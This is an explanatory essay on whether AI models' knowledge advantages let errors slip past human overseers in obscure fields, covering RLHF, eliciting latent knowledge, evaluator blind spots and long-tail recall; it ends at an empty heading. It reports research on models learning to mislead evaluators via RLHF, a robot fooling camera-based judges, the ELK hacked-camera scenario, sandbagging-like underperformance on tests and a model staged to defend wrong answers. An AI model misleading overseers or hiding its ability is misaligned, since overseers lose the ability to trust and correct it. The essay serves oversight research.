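# AI knowledge advantages over human overseers in obscure domains

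## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions and write text after training on a very large body of writing. That writing includes the literature of thousands of narrow fields, so a single model will discuss gallbladder surgery, the law of evidence and the grammar of an invented language in the same tone. Somebody still has to decide which of its answers to accept. AI safety researchers call this oversight, and in many narrow fields few people can do it. It is unclear whether oversight fails mostly in those fields, partly because a field can be obscure in more than one way, and partly because a model that knows more than its reviewer may also make fewer mistakes for the reviewer to miss.

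*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments that early-2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about 55 questions in surgical medicine and 48 in Lojban, a constructed language with a small community of speakers. Specialists checked the arguments sentence by sentence and marked anything illogical, untrue or misleading. A surgical resident and a general practitioner reviewed the surgery arguments, a job many other doctors could have done. Few people could have replaced the main Lojban reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language and had produced its longest translation.

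Both reviewers objected to 598 of the 2,383 surgical sentences (25%) and to 1,102 of the 1,938 Lojban sentences (57%). These shares are high because the researchers asked for arguments on both sides of every question, so half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. The models still did much worse in Lojban. The counts don't measure how many errors an ordinary reviewer would have missed, since the researchers sought out people who could spot them. Someone with no training in either subject can ask a doctor for a second opinion on the surgical answer, but will mostly have to judge the Lojban answer by how convincing it sounds.

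### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Developers train it on a huge quantity of text to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one), and they keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to improve the predictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two of its models of June 2026, lists the training data as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning material that AI models generate. The model learns facts from this text rather than having them entered one at a time. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact's expected contribution to the parameter adjustments is proportional to how often it appears. A few facts appear constantly, but most appear rarely, and these rare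 facts make up the long tail.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the same name and the dates in office, then stopped. Lambert describes this further training, known as post-training, as largely drawing out what the model learned in pretraining, though he thinks the description fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind recent frontier models. To the extent that he is right, a model can have knowledge from pretraining that none of the people who do its post-training share.

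### How people judge the answers

The best-known way to bring human judgement into post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then use reinforcement learning to shift the first model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters compare answers because people are often better at choosing between two than at writing a full one, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Lambert adds a point that matters a good deal in obscure fields: the answer a rater chooses may only be the better of two wrong ones.

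Human raters no longer do all of this work. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI rater costs less than a cent. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer directly. For areas with no objective test, such as financial analysis and advertising copy, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Mercor, which recruits such professionals, told the outlet that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Spread over thousands of narrow fields, that is a handful each, and the popular fields presumably get most of them. One worker in the article, a former content marketer, graded chatbot conversations on points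 such as how well the bot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, and an answer can do well on both while containing a confident error about a specialist subject.

After release, users take over judging the AI's output. Some press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but more often a user, such as a lawyer or programmer, reads the output and decides whether to act on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this kind of review does not scale easily when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, works faster than a person can follow or outside the reviewer's expertise.

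With tests, specialists do the judging in advance by writing an answer key, and anyone can then score a model against it. A much-cited example is GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. PhD experts answer about 65% of its questions correctly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that the strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test appeared in late 2023, and that the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. But a field with only five experts may never get a test like this, because specialists have to write the key.

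### Knowing more and getting errors past review

The overseer is the person or team that judges an AI system's outputs, in training or in use, or a weaker model that does so for them. The model's information advantage is how much more often it is right than its unaided overseer would be on the same questions. If GPQA's PhD experts were the overseers, the leading model's advantage would be roughly 29 percentage points, though the World Economic Forum itself warns that the comparison is imperfect. That figure doesn't show whether the experts could identify the 6% of answers that the model gets wrong.

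The oversight gap is the available overseers' inability to tell a model's right outputs from its wrong or misleading ones. It is measured by the uncaught error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass review. The oversight gap is different from the information advantage, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly in a field where its overseer alone would get 40 right. The information advantage is 55 points. If the overseer knows too little to judge the answers and approves them all, five errors get through and the uncaught error rate is 5%. In another field, the model gets 60 right and the overseer alone would get 55, an advantage of only 5 points. This overseer catches half of the model's 40 errors and the other 20 get through, so the uncaught error rate is 20%. The rate is four times as high in the second field,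 even though the overseer there catches half the errors, because the model makes eight times as many.

An overseer who rejected every output would have an uncaught error rate of zero but would be useless, so we also want to know how many correct answers an overseer rejects.

Checkability is how easily someone can show an answer to be right or wrong without the knowledge needed to produce it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour to give. The rater didn't need to know how to control the robot's joints, since anyone can see whether it has flipped. Writing a formula for the same movement took the researchers two hours, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

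Obscure subjects can be checkable too, at least in part. The Lojban questions in *FindTheFlaws* asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and a parser, a program that applies the language's formal rules, can check that. It cannot check the model's explanation, where the reviewers found the flawed sentences. Even the grammar was open to dispute. The second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither sentence was correct, and the main reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the rules in question makes a sentence ungrammatical.

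### Scarce documents and scarce experts

Document scarcity means that the model's training data contains few texts on a subject, which limits what the model can learn about it. Expert scarcity means that few people are able and available to judge answers on the subject, which limits who can correct the model. Lojban has both kinds of scarcity and common surgery has neither, while many other subjects have only one.

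Some medical questions have been written about extensively, yet hardly anyone can judge the answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the observation that even the best specialists each know only one narrow area. A model may have read the enormous literatures of both cardiology and oncology, but a case that involves both fields can be beyond any one doctor. A model's information advantage over its human overseers can be largest in fields like this.

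The cardiologist in such a case can still say that the trouble is not the heart. Yin and colleagues derive a way to estimate a model's accuracy using only judgments that an option is wrong, provided that each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist responsible for one option. By their formula, it takes three and a half such judgments to match the precision of one confirmed answer when a model is right 80% of the time on four-option questions. The method also needs a specialist for every option, so it helps when expertise is split among many people but does little when that expertise is missing.

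Amharic is the opposite case. Tens of millions of people speak it, yet Badhe and colleagues name it, along with Sepedi, among the African languages on which models do badly, partly because data is scarce. Crafts taught by demonstration, with little written down, are similar. In such subjects the model may have no information advantage, since any fluent speaker or experienced practitioner knows more. Its errors can still go uncaught if none of those people review its output. This is why the definition of expert scarcity includes the word "available". A developer without Amharic-speaking raters is short of experts, however many people speak the language. The model's tone won't reveal the errors either, because models asked about thinly documented subjects often give a fluent false answer instead of expressing doubt.

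### What training rewards

An uncaught error in training does more damage than a single wrong answer, because RLHF rewards what overseers approve. An error they cannot see gets the same reward as a correct answer, and possibly more if it reads better. OpenAI's researchers saw a simple version of this in the same 2017 project. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled evaluators by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. They could fix the problem because they understood what the evaluators were failing to see. It is much less obvious what to add in a field that nobody on the project understands.

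Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the same mechanism on language models. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human rates it correct, and what reward it earns in training. Training acts directly only on the reward. In one experiment, they trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from human evaluations. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, they approved 6 percentage points more of the answers, while correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The uncaught error rate is a share of all answers, not just wrong ones, but it would have risen too because correctness was nearly flat. The experiment supports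 the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it operates in obscure fields, since the evaluators had the passage and lacked time more than expertise, and the model is small and old by the standards of 2026.

A sample set of grading criteria that Lambert reprints shows how the same thing could happen in a written answer. The prompt comes from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The ten criteria include listing exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, creating a sense of intrigue, and using engaging language. One mentions accuracy, but none addresses whether the artifacts exist. A grader who doesn't know the relevant archaeology could give high marks to five invented artifacts, since these can be as intriguing as real ones. Lambert includes the list to illustrate the format, and it isn't evidence that any model has learned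 to make up artifacts this way.

Users face a version of this problem that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call a potential "dependency trap". Users want AI help where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to come by, but they need that judgement to know whether the help is reliable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also expect reviewers to defer too much to a system they think knows more than they do. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to address the problem, such as having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production, though undocumented use is possible.

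The evidence on whether the problem is really worse in obscure fields comes from different kinds of work. Some of it is theory. Some measures how models do on rare facts, how specialists score against models, and how often the specialists' answer keys are wrong. In some experiments weak models train strong ones, and in others people check models that know more than they do. There are also observations of machine-written text in languages with few readers, and reports of single cases in which a model found something that specialists had missed.

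## Theory: when knowing less than the model stops an overseer catching errors

Three numbers are enough to compare a model's information advantage with its uncaught error rate. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly, *h* the share the overseer would answer correctly without help, and *d* the share of the model's errors that the overseer catches. The information advantage is *a* − *h*. The uncaught error rate is (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), the share of answers that are wrong times the share of wrong answers the overseer misses. Since *h* is not in the second formula, the overseer's own knowledge affects the uncaught error rate only so far as it raises *d*.

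The four fields below are imaginary, and so are their numbers.

| Field | *a* | *h* | *d* | Information advantage | Uncaught error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many documents, many experts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 10 points | 1% |
| B: many documents, few experts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 50 points | 8% |
| C: few documents, few experts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 10 points | 40% |
| D: like C, but a machine can check the answers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 10 points | 0% |

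As in the earlier example, the field where the model has the largest advantage is not the one with the most uncaught errors. The overseers in Fields B and C both miss 80% of the errors, and five times as many get through in C only because the model makes five times as many there. To reduce uncaught errors in Field C to 8% of answers, its overseer would have to catch 84% of the errors. Field D has no uncaught errors, but half of the model's answers there are discarded.

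These results depend on some assumptions that may not hold. The example gives B and C the same *d*, though a model that is usually right might make its overseer less watchful, or its mistakes might be subtler. It also has the model answer every question, including those it knows nothing about. Finally, the overseers in B and C catch only 20% of the model's errors, though they could answer 40% of the questions themselves. If their knowledge were unrelated to the model's and they trusted their own answers, they would catch at least 40% of the errors. They catch fewer either because they defer to the model or because they mostly know things it also gets right.

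### Three hypotheses

According to the obscurity hypothesis, oversight gaps concentrate in obscure fields, those with few documents or few experts. If so, oversight should be worse in Fields B, C and D than in Field A, but Field D is a problem for the hypothesis.

The expert-scarcity hypothesis is that uncaught errors concentrate in fields with many documents and few experts, such as Field B. A model there has read enough to be persuasive, and hardly anyone knows enough to object. With the numbers above, the hypothesis can't be true of the uncaught error rate, because a model that is right 90% of the time can't have an uncaught error rate above 10%. It could be true if models mostly declined to answer in thinly documented fields. It could also be true of errors that only a knowledgeable model can make.

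The checkability hypothesis is that oversight gaps depend on how easily someone can check an answer, regardless of how obscure the field is. Fields C and D are equally obscure, but their uncaught error rates are 40% and zero. A well-known subject with many experts could still have a large oversight gap if nobody can check the answers, as with forecasts of the economy thirty years from now.

Accuracy scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these hypotheses is right, because each is partly a claim about *d*. Researchers also have to record which errors the reviewers caught.

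### Mistakes and misreports

A model makes an honest mistake when it gives a wrong answer because it has no better one. It misreports when it represents the right answer internally but gives a different one. Document scarcity leads to honest mistakes but limits misreports, because a model can't withhold what it never learned. The expert-scarcity hypothesis is therefore more plausible for misreports than for errors in general.

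*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how ordinary training could produce a model that misreports. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate best. Many of these actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One series might end with the diamond gone and a hacked camera still showing it on its pedestal, and people would approve because the footage looks right. Yet the predictor must represent the hacking somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

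An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on questions about simple situations, where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will still answer truthfully in situations where they are unsure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports, say, that it is in a robber's bag. The human simulator instead works out and reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in the hacked camera example. When asked whether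 the diamond is on its pedestal, the human simulator says yes and the direct translator says no.

On questions that people can judge correctly, the answer a person would believe is the true one, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. Nothing in the training data then favors the honest one. If people mislabel some questions, the data favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside, since the problem arises without them. Both difficulties should be worse in a field with few experts, because the available overseers can judge fewer questions with confidence and probably get more labels wrong.

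In early 2022 the center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, since the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone has hacked the camera. But a reporter could also vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations that fit the footage. Another idea was to penalize a reporter whose answer changes abruptly when the predictor's internal state barely changes. This fails if the predictor stores information as something like sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but greatly changes its meaning.

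The center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so a single imaginable failure was enough to reject a proposal. These counterexamples don't show that real models behave like human simulators. Some researchers look for direct evidence by probing models' internals.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a capable model can avoid learning some of the errors in its feedback but tends to learn the systematic ones, because a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, explains a lot of the feedback. A misconception that most nonspecialists share would be systematic in this way.

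Their proposed fix is to tell the model during training how reliable each evaluator is, then ask it to answer as it would for an ideal one. They tried this on a small model rewarded for accepting users' sums, right or wrong. The model then accepted 22% of wrong sums, compared with 48% after ordinary training, though the method didn't work in three of nine runs. The method also requires knowing how the evaluators go wrong, which may be hard to find out in an obscure field.

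### Answers an overseer cannot tell apart

An overseer can catch an error, whether a mistake or a misreport, only if it looks different to them from a correct answer. Mahran (2026) builds a theory of AI evaluation on this point in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Mahran sorts everything an evaluator might see into a partition, a set of classes whose members look the same to that evaluator. The evaluator cannot give different verdicts to members of the same class.

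In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to a problem. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into just ten classes, each containing one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. Longer grading instructions won't separate the two if the judge still reads only the final answer.

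*d* can be misleading because it doesn't count the correct answers an overseer rejects. Suppose the overseer in Field B cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and rejects one answer in five at random. In a hundred answers, they catch on average 2 of the 10 errors, which gives the *d* of 0.2 in the table, but they also reject 18 of the 90 correct answers. An overseer who catches two errors and rejects nothing else has the same *d* and is far more useful.

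Mahran also proves that evaluators can't discover such a blind spot by looking at the two things separately, because the two look identical to them. Measuring *d* therefore requires a reviewer who sees more than the overseer does, or an independent way to establish the answers. In a field with few experts, the rate of uncaught errors may be high without anyone being able to find out.

Most of the theory concerns tests of what a model can do. In principle, a model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can behave exactly like a less capable one, so passing a test shows its minimum ability but not its maximum. Mahran connects this to latent knowledge. On this reading, an overseer can't tell the direct translator from the human simulator because the overseer is limited.

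A second observer helps if they see something the first one misses. In the worked example, a judge who reads only the answers and someone who reads only the reasoning can together distinguish all twenty solutions. A second judge who reads only the answers would add nothing. The specialists in Yin and colleagues' method complement each other in much the same way, since each can rule out one option.

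The theory assumes that an overseer either can or cannot tell two answers apart, while actual reviewers have hunches that are right somewhat more often than chance. Mahran leaves open how well the results carry over to real oversight. The theory isn't specifically about obscure fields, but its general point that effort does not make up for an inability to tell answers apart is relevant to them. An overseer can, however, ask the model for something else to examine.

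### Checking what one could not have produced

Theoretical computer science has a well-developed account of how a weak checker can verify a much stronger party's claims. In an interactive proof, a prover of unlimited ability makes a claim, and a verifier with limited resources asks questions that are likely to expose a false claim. A standard example is checking the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same randomly chosen column of zeros and ones takes much less work than redoing the multiplication, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks.

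Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Under their assumptions about human error, five random checks of a matrix product limit the chance of accepting a wrong one to 3.3%. For a person who redoes the whole multiplication with the same total effort, the limit is 6.2%, because the longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc did not measure these error rates on people.

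Their guarantee against accepting a false claim requires that the claim be definitely true or false, and that each check have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The person must have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly, and must accept the claim only after enough checks have passed. For true claims to be accepted too, the model must supply usable answers and the person must have time for all the checks, because a review that runs out of time ends in rejection.

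An overseer may need many checks to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues imagine a conference organizer who wants to confirm that a model's schedule contains no clashes. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and compares it with the records. With 100 requirements, a faulty schedule may break only one, so a single check has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. If the organizer also does each comparison correctly 90% of the time, the chance that a faulty schedule passes *n* checks can be as high as (1 − 0.009)^*n*, which falls below 5% only after 332 checks. Each extra check also increases the risk of rejecting a good schedule by mistake.

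This answers the worry that people can't oversee what they couldn't produce, but only for some claims. The organizer needs no talent for scheduling, because a schedule breaks down into comparisons that anyone can make. A model's claim that a manuscript dates from the 1340s doesn't break down like that. The manuscript's owner can ask for evidence, and the model can cite the handwriting and the paper, but judging those takes expertise the owner lacks. If the model cites a catalog, the owner can confirm that the entry exists, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, checking a source does not show that the source is correct. Their argument explains how a field could be obscure and still easy to oversee, as the checkability hypothesis requires, but it doesn't show how many obscure fields are like that.

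They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another, with no people involved and no checks of guaranteed strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and defended its answers to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 198 questions from GPQA, the doctoral-level science test, 47 of Sonnet's first answers were wrong and Haiku accepted 7 of those unchanged, an uncaught error rate of 3.5% of all questions. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, 417 first answers were wrong and Haiku accepted 134 of those, a rate of 26%.

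By the formula, Sonnet's lower accuracy alone would have raised the rate to about 12% if Haiku had kept catching errors as well as it did on GPQA. The rest of the increase came from a drop in *d* from 85% to 68%, counting an error as caught whenever Haiku did not accept it unchanged. The 68% overstates Haiku's ability to detect errors, because Haiku also failed to accept 75% of the correct answers. It therefore accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

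Another of their simulations comes close to a staged misreport. The researchers gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defenses, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was arguing with a smaller model, though the difference could be chance. These low rates came from questions where Haiku was already good at telling right answers from wrong, and the researchers did not repeat the test on the harder exam.

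### Why facts seen once imply errors

The number of errors an overseer has to catch depends first on the model's accuracy, and a statistical argument links accuracy to document scarcity. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes this argument for a model that generates statements unprompted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

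The argument is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training data consists of many statements of people's birthdays, some of them repeated, and the model is then asked about people who come up as often as they do in the data. The training data alone is enough to estimate the share of questions about people whose birthdays the model never saw. If we remove one statement at random, it will be missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. So the share of statements that appear once, called the singleton rate, is close to the chance that the next question is about a birthday the model has not seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

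A model that always answers has to guess at these birthdays, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one it will nearly always be wrong. If 20% of the birthday statements appear once, the model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain, and δ is a limited version of this test for the model's probabilities. For birthdays and a hundred million training examples, the middle two terms come to about 2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% would therefore have an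 error rate of at least 18%.

Once-seen facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data altogether. This is not a claim that models get once-seen facts wrong, since a model might memorize every one of them.

One early version of the bound assumes only that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala must also assume that unseen facts are equally likely to come up. The singleton rate also doesn't predict actual error rates precisely. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried treating the bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data.

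Some obscure knowledge also falls outside the argument. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, or about facts that appear more than once in the data. The grammar of a little-known language mostly follows rules, so a model could in principle learn it from modest data. To learn the names of a village's past mayors, it would need data that includes each name. Even facts that appear more than once can still produce errors. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, yet models were notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason.

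A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. A system that looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never make an error of this kind. The bound does not apply to such a system because it requires calibration, and the system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, since simply rescaling a poorly calibrated model's probabilities could improve its predictions. Post-training does not have to preserve calibration, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors on arbitrary facts are inevitable only for models that have not yet been post-trained.

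They argue that later models still guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

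Abstention could eliminate the difference in uncaught error rates between Fields B and C. Suppose the model in Field C declined to answer 40 of the 50 questions it would otherwise get wrong. It would give ten wrong answers, the overseer would miss eight, and the uncaught error rate would be 8%, the same as in Field B. So whether thinly documented fields are as bad as Field C depends on how often models can recall rare facts and how often they decline to answer when they can't.

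## Studies of rare facts and rare programming languages

To measure how much models know about thinly documented subjects, researchers have to compare a model's answers with the number of training documents relevant to each question. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to do this on a large scale. It showed how to measure document scarcity for individual facts, though the models it studied are now very old and later work has considerably updated its findings.

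### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which software finds the names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that different ways of writing Dante's name all count as the same person. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections used to train language models. This took about three weeks and produced a list, for each entity, of the documents that mention it. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted a document as relevant if it was on both Dante's list and Florence's.

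A document has to mention both names in a question to help a model answer it. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names did not predict accuracy. A fact can therefore be rare even when it is about a famous person.

A document can also mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 may therefore include only about ten documents that state the fact.

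Even with such rough counts, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on those questions was not because they were harder.

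That comparison is weak evidence, since finding a fact on a page is a different task from remembering it, so Kandpal and colleagues tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on the remaining 70% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that originally had few. The second model also got 30% less training, which probably explains a little of the drop.

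On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the size of the BLOOM models grew by a given factor. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on such questions, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM. They didn't expect more training text to help much either. The five collections, though assembled by different groups, covered the same facts in similar proportions, so another one would mostly add documents about facts that were already well covered. Letting a model look up documents as it answers seemed more promising.

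Other researchers found the same weakness, among them Mallen and colleagues (2023), who built the PopQA question set. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in this area typically took the errors as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues doubted that explanation. A model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have learned that it was Oasis, or it may have learned this but be unable to recall it. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times and had a Gemini model grade the more than four million answers.

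In the test for encoding, the model receives a Wikipedia passage, a little over 100 words long on average, that stops just before the answer, and it has to continue the sentence. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either version.

Recall questions cover a fact without including the source passage. Direct questions follow the order of the source text, such as where Oasis played its first gig. Reverse questions flip that order, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each type has two wordings, and the model counts as knowing the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four questions.

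The best models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly, and 11–12% when they used thinking, which here means working through intermediate text before answering. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. None of the questions needs multi-step reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it already stores.

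These results also help explain why the earlier forecast was so pessimistic. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Making a model bigger mostly adds storage, which the leading models no longer lack for facts like these.

The researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro's results on popular facts, the fifth whose pages had the most visits, with its results on rare facts, the fifth whose pages had the fewest.

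| | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Across the leading models, the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests when given a helpful passage, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded, even without thinking. The researchers picked facts they judged hard to guess from the passage, but a strong model may still have guessed some. Nearly every fact passes the lenient encoding test, so that test can show little difference between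 popular and rare facts. The gap in recall is more reliable because both groups of facts faced the same strict test.

A model's information advantage over an overseer depends partly on how someone asks the question. Turning thinking on helps, particularly with rare facts. Rewording the question does not seem to help on average, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical comparisons. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but when given four possible answers, the models did at least about as well on reverse questions. A model may therefore be better at recognizing a right answer about a rare subject than at producing one, which would make it more useful as a checker than its own answers suggest.

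Recall failures also make it harder to tell honest mistakes from misreports. A model that has stored the right answer but gives a different one seems to be misreporting, but it may be unable to retrieve what it stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what other researchers call latent knowledge is knowledge the model fails to recall but would recall in the right context. If so, evidence that a model has stored the right answer doesn't show that the model is withholding it.

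None of this shows that models know much about truly obscure subjects. Visits to a Wikipedia page measure how many people are curious about its subject, and a page that hardly anyone reads can still summarize a well-documented one. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers probably give it priority in training. They also discarded any fact whose questions proved ambiguous when a model with web search tried to answer them. This filter left about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates and may have favored facts with good coverage online. The researchers describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that the results may not apply to other text. The error bound for facts seen once in training concerns much rarer facts, such as the birthday of someone who has no Wikipedia page.

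Results from specialist fields are less encouraging. Badhe and colleagues describe a medical study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in patients' records, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. They also report that models can do well on bar exam questions yet often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedural rules and seldom-cited cases. A local statute may exist in only a few documents, and the lawyers who know it well may all work in one town.

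### The same problems in rare programming languages

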